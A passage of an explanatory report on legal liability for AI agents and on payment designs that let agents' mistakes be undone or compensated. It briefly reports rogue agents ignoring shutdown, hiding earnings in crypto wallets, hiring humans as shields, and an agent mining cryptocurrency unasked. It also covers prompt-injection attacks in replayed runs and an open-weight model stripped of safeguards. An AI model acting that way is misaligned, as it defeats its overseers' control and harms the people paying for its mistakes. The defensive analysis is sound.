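The draft's main author told Spotlight Delaware, a local news site, that the draft seeks to protect owners from liability for what the AI does. Jenkins (2026) reports that the law professor Ann Lipton doubts the protection would work and asks why anyone would want to protect the owners of Skynet, the murderous AI in the *Terminator* films. Secretary of State Charuni Patibanda-Sanchez and John Nay, founder of the company Norm Ai, presented the plan in *Delaware proposes testing the AIC, a new legal entity for agents* (2026). The Next Web's *Delaware wants to give AI agents their own legal identity* objects that Patibanda-Sanchez would run the scheme and Nay's firm is building it. That is a reason for outsiders to check the capital requirement closely, because a low minimum would suit the companies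 applying and leave victims with little to recover.

### Laws that deny personhood

Idaho and Utah already deny AI legal personhood by law. Ohio's House Bill 469, introduced in September 2025, would also declare AI systems non-sentient, bar them from owning property and make their owners or users responsible for harm the systems cause. The bill lapses if the legislature doesn't pass it before the session ends around the new year.

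A law that holds owners responsible for their agents and rules out claims against the agents gives the victim a clear defendant when the agent has a solvent owner in Ohio. Supporters of A-corps object that such a law leaves victims of ownerless agents with nobody to sue. This is a serious problem if the agent has $200,000 in its wallet and only the lack of a defendant prevents repayment.

Lawmakers could give victims a way to recover losses when no court can reach an agent's owner, and they wouldn't have to make the agent a legal person. Courts sell ships to pay claims against them, even though a ship can't vote, marry or run a company. Ohio could deny agents personhood and still let victims bring claims against assets under an agent's control. The court would notify anyone who might own the assets. If no owner came forward, it would pay the victims from whatever a bank, exchange or issuer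 was able to hand over.

### Keeping agents out of the payment system

Hadfield and colleagues consider limiting how much money rogue agents can accumulate. Regulators could require agents to pass compliance checks before they transact, restrict the kinds of payments they make, and set procedures for freezing accounts linked to rogue agents. Current agent payment systems mostly standardise how agents pay, which does not stop them from accumulating wealth.

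A freeze needs clear criteria for calling an agent rogue. An agent that ignores its owner's shutdown command is a fairly clear case. An agent that keeps trading after its owner dies may be carrying out the owner's last instructions, and the heirs may want it to continue. A short hold, like those suggested earlier for exchange accounts, would give someone time to contact the estate.

Agents could also hire people to get around the checks. Pearson suggests that an agent might pay someone to open an account and act as its legal and financial shield. That could be an improvement for a victim, because a bank can identify the account holder and a court can find them. The account holder could also face claims much larger than what the agent paid them.

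The main worry is that strict rules would drive agents towards cryptocurrency. Hadfield and colleagues describe a rogue AI that can't use banks, so it works in the informal economy and stores its earnings in hidden wallets. That would make recovery harder, especially if the earnings were in ether, which, unlike USDC, has no issuer that can freeze it. If banks turned away all agents, honest ones would move to cryptocurrency too, and investigators would have more legitimate traffic to search through. Banks could instead serve agents that have an identified principal and cap the principal's total spending.

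Hadfield and colleagues suggest that AI companies train agents to use only regulated currencies, or to refuse cryptocurrency unless a human explicitly asks for it. Such training could prevent cases like the Alibaba research agent that began mining cryptocurrency without instructions. But it wouldn't stop a determined operator. Arbel and colleagues, for example, cite a version of an OpenAI open-weight model from which users had removed most of the safeguards.

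Pearson argues that agents depend on human businesses, which operate under human laws, for computing power, hardware and energy, so even a currency invented by agents would have to be convertible into something those businesses accept. The economist Shruti Rajagopalan, whom Pearson quotes, would treat an unregistered agent like a ship without a flag, so that any law-abiding provider may refuse to serve it. Some providers would still take the money, and an agent could run on hardware that a paid helper keeps at home. But each provider that refused would leave the agent with fewer places to buy computing power, probably at higher prices, and its savings would run out sooner.

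## Designing agent payments so that they can be undone

An ordinary agent with an owner and permission to spend can still pay the wrong person, and cutting risky agents off from the payment system does not address that mistake. Designers can prepare for it by making payments cancellable or by setting money aside to cover the loss.

### What makes an action undoable

Waghmare and Sufi (2026), in *Can You Undo It?*, give three conditions for putting things back exactly as they were before an agent acted:

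- there is a complete record of the earlier state;
- the principal already has the power to restore it without anyone else's help;
- no outsider has seen, received or acted on the change.

An agent that saves a copy of a private file before editing it meets all three conditions. A completed payment usually meets only the condition about records. The account statement or ledger shows the old balance, but the principal can't take the money back alone, and an outsider has already received it. Exact restoration is realistic only until the recipient gets control of the money. Designers can delay that moment or have other money ready to compensate the payer afterwards.

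Few agents come with a way to undo mistakes or challenge what the agent did. *Always-On Agents* (2026), a survey of research on agents with long-lasting memory, found a way to roll back mistakes in only 27 of 435 works. *When Agents Act Unwatched* (Shi and DiFranzo, 2026) examined 63 public papers and documents about agents. Of these, 37 clearly showed records of what the agent did, two showed a means of recovery, and one showed a way for people to challenge the result. The sample wasn't random, and companies may have controls they don't publish. Shi and DiFranzo add that a request for approval comes too late if it appears after the payment.

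Restoring an old state can also erase later changes. In Waghmare and Sufi's tests, replacing an edited file with the saved copy erased a colleague's later work every time. Merging the versions preserved that work when it was in a separate paragraph; otherwise, it left the conflict for a person to settle. Resetting an agent's wallet to yesterday's balance would undo today's legitimate purchases, so a refund has to target one payment. *Always-On Agents* recommends linking every outside effect to the records that justified it. Someone who later finds a fake invoice in the agent's memory could list all the payments the agent made because of it.

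### Five levels of reversibility

Waghmare and Sufi sort actions into five levels and suggest how much freedom an agent should have at each. They rated 536 tools that agents can use through the Model Context Protocol, a common standard for connecting AI models to software.

| Level | What someone can do afterwards | Suggested rule for the agent | Tools |
|---|---|---|---|
| R0, no effect | There is nothing to undo | Act freely | 333 (62.1%) |
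| R1, restorable | Restore the exact earlier state | Act, then notify | 31 (5.8%) |
| R2, compensable | Reach an acceptable equivalent at a known, limited cost | Ask, or use an approved budget | 18 (3.4%) |
| R3, hard to recover | Recover with a person's help, an outside process or open-ended effort | Ask every time | 39 (7.3%) |
| R4, irreversible | Neither recall the effect nor compensate for it | Never act alone | 115 (21.5%) |

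By these definitions, a hotel booking with a fixed cancellation fee would be R2. A card purchase that only a chargeback can reverse would probably be R3, because a bank has to decide. Ether sent from a self-custodied wallet to an unknown thief would be R4.

The rule for R2 suggests a more useful kind of spending limit, which counts the cost of undoing a purchase instead of its price. An agent with a $100 limit could make a $5,000 booking with a $50 cancellation fee, but would have to ask before buying a nonrefundable $200 ticket. This works only if someone checks the booking before the cancellation period ends.

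Of the 203 tools that change something, 57% are rated R4, or irreversible. The share across all 536 tools is lower because most of them only read information. These figures don't show how often agents use each tool, and the ratings are drafts that Waghmare and Sufi produced with AI assistance.

The human review gives more reason for caution. Sufi considered 150 of the tools and left two, both functions of the payments company Stripe, unrated for lack of evidence. Of the other 148 ratings, only 75 matched the draft, while 67 were higher and six were lower. The sample included all 31 tools rated restorable in the draft, but Sufi gave only two tools that rating. The 51% match rate suggests that the definitions leave too much room for judgement, for example over whether notifying an outsider makes a change irreversible. It doesn't measure the registry's accuracy, because Sufi approved most of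 the ratings in batches after seeing an AI's suggestions.

Waghmare and Sufi also replayed 2,158 recorded runs by Claude 3.7 Sonnet, a model from early 2025, to see when their system would have asked for approval. In 29 runs, they could link a successful attack to a particular action. Their system would have paused before all 29 actions, while a simpler rule based on whether an action reads or changes data would have paused before 18. The whole improvement came from treating visits to web pages as possible leaks of information.

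The improvement added only nine approval requests across 1,209 harmless runs, bringing the total number of requests to 1,904. But both systems interrupt people often. Of the 770 harmless runs that originally succeeded, only 119 would have finished without a request under the new system. Shi and DiFranzo warn that constant approvals lead to fatigue and superficial consent, and a user who gets a request in 85% of successful tasks may well stop reading them. The replay can't show whether people would have stopped the attacks when asked.

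### Undoing a trip one booking at a time

Database designers faced a similar problem decades ago. A long transaction can delay other work by locking data until it finishes. *Sagas* (Garcia-Molina and Salem, 1987) proposed splitting it into a series of shorter transactions, called a saga. The system guarantees that either every step succeeds or it runs compensating transactions to make up for the steps already completed.

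Suppose an agent is arranging a trip with a $600 flight, a $400 hotel and a hire car:

1. It books the flight and logs the confirmation number and the way to cancel.
2. It books the hotel and logs the same details.
3. It tries to hire a car, but none is available, and it can't find an alternative.
4. It cancels the hotel and gets back $400.
5. It cancels the flight and gets back $450, because the airline keeps $150.

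Every cancellation worked, but the customer lost $150 and has no trip. Microsoft's *Compensating Transaction pattern*, a guide for programmers, warns that undoing a booking may not bring a full refund. It recommends leaving irreversible steps until all important checks have succeeded. Here, the agent should have reserved the hotel and car before buying the flight, although the fare might have risen in the meantime. The guide also suggests letting the customer decide whether to cancel, since someone who can't get one hotel may want to book another rather than lose the flights.

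*Robust Agent Compensation (RAC)* (Perera, Hapuarachchi and colleagues, 2026) describes a version of this built for AI agents. The software logs every action, retries temporary failures, and looks for alternatives. If those steps fail, it cancels the logged actions in reverse order. An AI model may help find an alternative or a missing cancellation method, but ordinary code controls the order of the cancellations. On complex tasks from two benchmarks, methods that rely on a language model to plan the recovery needed 1.5 to 8 times as much time and text processing as RAC, and sometimes the difference was larger.

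By default, RAC treats an action as having no side effects if it can't find a way to cancel it, which is dangerous for payments. Perera and colleagues acknowledge that this is a simplification. RAC would treat a stablecoin transfer with no refund function as having nothing to undo, even though it might be the only step that nobody can undo. Waghmare and Sufi's system is safer because it treats an unrecognised action as irreversible.

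An agent may also pay twice if it loses its connection just after paying and thinks the payment failed. Microsoft advises programmers to make each step safe to repeat. The agent can attach a unique reference number to the payment and reuse it when retrying, so that the bank or seller can reject the duplicate.

### Caps, holds and escrow

An agent can use a log to find what to cancel, but the recipient or the payment rail still has to allow the cancellation. Designs that make cancellation possible, or compensate the payer when it isn't, differ in the following ways.

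| Design | What it locks | Who can seek money back | For how long | Who decides |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spending cap | Nothing | Nobody, since a cap only blocks new payments | Not applicable | Bank or wallet software |
| Hold | The payment | Payer | Until the hold ends | Payer |
| Escrow | The payment | Buyer | Until acceptance or a deadline | A third party or a program |
| Reversible token | Disputed tokens, after a freeze | Sender | About four days | Randomly chosen judges |
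| Operator's bond | The operator's own money | Person harmed | Until the claim deadline | A formula, or arbitrators |
| Collateral and insurance | The agent's fee and its operator's collateral | User | Until the claim deadline | An evaluator |

A spending cap limits how much there is to recover. If a faulty agent can spend $500 a day and its principal checks the account once a week, the agent can lose about $3,500 before anyone notices. The cap has to be enforced where the agent can't change it, such as at the bank or in the wallet's code.

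Mastercard's Verifiable Intent is one way to tell the payment network about a limit. *Quantifying Trust* (Hua, Peng and colleagues, 2026) explains that the user signs the limits in advance and the agent later produces two credentials for each purchase, one with the payment details for the network and one with the checkout details for the seller. Each can check its part without seeing the other's. With this system, the network could have refused the payment for the $1,000 chair in the earlier example.

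A hold stops the recipient from using the money for a fixed time. Reversecoin, a cryptocurrency from 2015, gave each account a separate key, kept offline, that could cancel a waiting payment or confirm it immediately. Wang, Wang and Boneh point out in *ERC-20R and ERC-721R* (2022) that a thief could steal this key or trick the owner into using it. An agent with the key could also skip the hold on its own payments, so the principal should keep the key.

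Wang and colleagues also describe a 2018 token design that let senders take back a payment at any time within 30 days. A customer could receive a service and then take the money back on day 28. A hold with free cancellation is therefore fair only if the seller can wait until the hold ends before delivering. A furniture shop can probably wait a day, but a seller of live market data can't, because the agent buying the data needs it immediately.

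Escrow deals with this by making the return depend on what the seller does. A third party or a smart contract holds the money and releases it when the seller delivers, so neither side can take it alone. Chan and colleagues note that a smart contract needs a reliable digital source of information about the conditions it enforces. It can check that a token has arrived, but not whether a builder has painted a house properly. Escrow also wouldn't help the buyer of the $1,000 chair, which arrived as described, unless the release conditions included the $200 limit.

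The payment system x402 doesn't include escrow. Hua and colleagues explain that a developer who wants to hold money back or release it after a dispute has to build that separately and use x402 only for the transfers.

### Reversible tokens

Wang and colleagues propose ERC-20R, a reversible version of the standard format for tokens on Ethereum. The recipient can spend the tokens immediately, but the sender can dispute the payment during a short period, perhaps four days:

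1. The sender submits evidence and deposits a stake.
2. A randomly chosen panel of, say, 12 judges takes up to a day or two to decide whether to freeze the money.
3. Both sides present their evidence, which could take weeks or months.
4. The judges return the money to the sender or release it to whoever had it.

If the judges refuse the freeze, the sender loses the stake. The judges get the same fee however they vote.

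The freeze follows the tokens into other accounts. If a thief receives 100 tokens, keeps 20 and sends the rest to two accomplices, the contract freezes tokens in all three accounts. Wang and colleagues accept that the choice of whose tokens to freeze is arbitrary when stolen and legitimate tokens mix, as it is with the tracing methods described earlier. Suppose a trader has 10 tokens, receives 10 stolen ones, and then pays 10 to Ann and later 10 to Ben. The contract freezes Ben's tokens but not Ann's because it starts with the most recent payment, even though Ben may have sold the trader something in good faith.

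Because the freeze follows the tokens, a delay of a day or two does less damage than it would with an ordinary stablecoin. But the sender still has to complain quickly, because the contract rejects any freeze after the dispute period, even if the judges approve it. If the period is four days and the judges take two, a principal who notices the mistake on the third day is too late.

A thief could swap the reversible tokens for ordinary ether, leaving the exchange with the disputed tokens. A careful exchange would therefore wait for the dispute period to end before completing the swap. Wang and colleagues expect this inconvenience to lead to more reversible tokens, and they call reversibility "viral". The delay could just as easily make traders avoid tokens that take four days to convert. A thief might also redeem a reversible stablecoin for dollars, which destroys the tokens and leaves nothing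 to freeze unless the issuer also waits for the dispute period to end.

Wang and colleagues wrote working code and sketched a proof that the method freezes exactly the disputed amount if nobody has destroyed any tokens and there are no earlier freezes. They didn't try it with real judges or stolen money. Four years later, the issuers of USDT and USDC still decide whether to freeze tokens.

### Bonds posted by an agent's operator

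A bond can pay for damage even if nobody intercepts the original payment. *Bonded Recourse for Smart-Contract Settlement of Compensable Agent Side Effects* (Bindschaedler, Botha and Siebenbrunner, 2026) describes a system in which an agent's operator locks money in a smart contract before the agent acts. The contract specifies which actions it covers, how to repair the damage, what counts as evidence, and how to calculate the payout.

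If something goes wrong, software first tries to repair the damage, and the customer can then claim for any remaining loss. A formula sets the payout if an independent provider, such as the company hosting a database, has signed the evidence. Anyone can object during a waiting period by posting a bond of their own. Claims with weaker evidence, such as records signed only by the operator's software, go to arbitrators.

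The system suits accidents such as deleting too many database records or running up a cloud-computing bill. It excludes irreversible transfers, so it wouldn't cover a stablecoin payment to a thief. An operator could still promise a fixed sum for that kind of loss, but the loss couldn't be repaired to reduce the claim.

Bindschaedler and colleagues tested the system on simulated database errors. It reduced uncompensated harm by 49.8%, with a margin of error of 12.6 percentage points, compared with checking permissions and repairing damage locally. In one set of runs, uncompensated harm fell from 5,000 units to 2,470. Slightly more than half of that reduction, 1,332 units, came from not carrying out some of the harmful actions, and the other 1,198 came from payouts.

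An ordinary escrow company using the same payout rules did exactly as well. Putting the bond on a blockchain makes it harder for an operator to refuse payment, but it doesn't increase the amount available.

The system also relies on outsiders to challenge false claims. When nobody did so in the simulation, losses rose to about five times the normal level. A challenger who wins takes the other side's bond, so checking a claim is profitable only if it costs less than the bond. If the bond is $1 and checking costs $5, a challenger loses $4 even after winning. Small claims by or against agents are therefore likely to go unchecked unless someone pays for monitoring.

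Many agents may also fail at once. In the simulation, a bond ten times the maximum payout covered bursts of up to eight failures but was too small for 16. Thousands of copies of the same agent could misread the same web page on the same morning, so an operator can't safely size a bond by assuming that errors are independent.

Network fees may rule out small claims too. An undisputed claim uses about 1.85 million units of gas, the measure of work on Ethereum and similar blockchains. With ether at $3,000, that would cost about 6 cents at the fee level that Bindschaedler and colleagues measured on a test network, which is nearly a fifth of a 32-cent claim. At the much higher fee level they assume for Base, it would cost $278.

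### Adding insurance to the bond

*What do you do when your AI agent hallucinates with your money?* (Lichtenberg, 2026) describes an agent that is supposed to convert $10,000 into Canadian dollars but instead makes an unauthorised bet with borrowed money and loses everything. Refunding the agent's fee would do little to make up for the user's loss.

Hua and colleagues therefore separate the fee from the money the agent handles in their Agentic Risk Standard (ARS). They illustrate it with a $10 currency exchange and a $2 fee:

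1. The user puts the fee in escrow.
2. An insurer offers to cover the $10 for a premium of 20 cents, if the agent's operator locks up $1 as collateral.
3. The user pays the premium, the operator locks up the collateral, and only then does the agent get the $10.
4. The agent submits a bank receipt, and an evaluator compares it with the signed agreement.
5. If the exchange succeeded, the operator gets the fee and the collateral.
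6. If it failed for a reason the policy covers, the user gets the fee back, the operator can lose the collateral, and the insurer makes up the rest of the loss up to the policy's limit.

If the operator refuses to provide collateral, the job can go ahead only if a human agrees to bear the whole risk.

Hua and colleagues simulated 5,000 jobs in which the agent failed 15% of the time on average. When the insurer judged every risk perfectly and charged no profit margin, users' losses fell by 61%, but the insurer ended with a deficit of 1,412. A 10% margin was enough to make it solvent. At a 100% margin, losses fell by only 24%, because the share of insured jobs had dropped from 45% to 13%.

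These percentages are too generous because they leave out the premiums users paid. Hua and colleagues also chose the failure rates and the participants' behaviour themselves and didn't try to match real markets. For example, they assumed 90% of operators would provide a tiny amount of collateral but only 10% would cover the full sum.

The simulation is more useful for showing how much depends on judging the risk accurately. An insurer that failed to identify any of the risky jobs, and charged no margin, attracted far more customers with its low premiums and ended with a loss of 67,483. Hua and colleagues consider judging the risk the main obstacle to ARS. Car insurers have decades of accident records, while agents are new, and an update can suddenly change an agent's failure rate. Some of the paper's contributors work for T54 Labs and Virtuals Protocol, which are building this market, but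 the paper doesn't present the problem as solved.

### A $5,000 mistake

Suppose an agent pays $5,000 to a fake supplier that delivers nothing and immediately moves any money it can reach. Nobody can find the supplier. The table compares what happens if the principal discovers the mistake after one hour and after three days.

| Design | Found after one hour | Found after three days |
|---|---|---|
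| Immediate settlement | Principal loses $5,000 | Principal loses $5,000 |
| 24-hour hold | Nobody loses anything | Principal loses $5,000 |
| 20% bond | Principal loses $4,000, operator loses $1,000 | The same |
| 24-hour hold and 20% bond | Nobody loses anything | Principal loses $4,000, operator loses $1,000 |
| 20% collateral and insurance | Principal loses $128, operator loses $1,000, insurer loses $3,872 | The same |

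The bond and the insurance give the same result on both dates as long as the claims deadline hasn't passed. The $128 is the insurance premium under ARS's pricing formula if the insurer estimates a 2% chance of failure. The collateral covers $1,000, so the insurer expects to lose 2% of the other $4,000, or $80, and adds a 60% margin.

The hold is better than the bond if the principal is reasonably attentive. If the principal catches 70% of such mistakes within a day, the average loss is $1,500 with a hold and $4,000 with a bond. The bond is better only if the principal catches fewer than 20% in time. But many mistakes cost less than the whole payment. If the agent had overpaid an honest supplier by $800, a $1,000 bond could have covered all of it, even weeks later.

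"Nobody loses anything" is also true only because this supplier was a fraud. An honest supplier might have spent $4,500 making and shipping the goods within the first hour. If the principal could then cancel freely, the supplier would pay for a mistake by someone else's agent.

### What reversibility costs

At 5% annual interest, holding $5,000 for 24 hours costs only about 68 cents. But a shop that sells $10,000 of goods a day and waits four days for each payment always has $40,000 it can't use to buy stock or pay staff, which could be a serious problem for a small business.

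Bonds can tie up a lot of money. An operator with 1,000 purchases of $5,000 in progress would need a total of $1 million to back each purchase with a separate 20% bond. A shared bond of $100,000 would be far cheaper and would usually be enough, but if all the purchases failed together, it would repay customers only 2% of what they spent.

Sellers also dislike uncertainty, and Chan and colleagues note that online merchants may struggle to predict demand if cancellation rates vary widely. They suggest that governments might have to encourage reversible payments, as the United States did by giving cardholders the right to dispute fraudulent charges. Sellers could also offer a discount for immediately final payments. A user could then decide whether a day's protection is worth an extra 1%, and an agent could follow that choice automatically.

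Dishonest buyers will abuse any return they can trigger without giving a reason, as the 30-day token shows. Requiring evidence and a stake discourages them, but it also discourages honest people with small claims. For tiny payments, a spending cap works better, perhaps combined with an agreement that the seller will refund a whole batch of payments if a fault in the agent caused them.

Chan and colleagues also warn of moral hazard, the tendency to take less care when someone else bears the cost. If agents' mistakes are easy to undo, developers have less reason to build good oversight and users have less reason to monitor their agents. Whoever runs the system for returning money then pays for their carelessness. Chan and colleagues suggest offering rollbacks as a form of insurance, with a premium, a deductible (the initial part of a loss, which the user bears) or a co-payment (a share of the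 rest).

With a $100 deductible and a 10% co-payment, a user whose agent lost $5,000 would get back $4,410 and bear the other $590. That is enough to make most people check their agent's settings without ruining them over one mistake. But these terms do little to make developers more careful unless developers also pay when their agents fail. ARS partly achieves this by requiring more collateral for agents that the insurer considers riskier.

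A deductible on each payment, like the UK's £100 excess, would rule out claims for tiny purchases, so the deductible would have to apply to a month's total losses instead. In the earlier example, an agent wrongly spent $9,216 in 32-cent payments over eight hours. With a $100 deductible for the month and the same co-payment, the user would bear about $1,012 and the insurer would pay the remaining $8,204.
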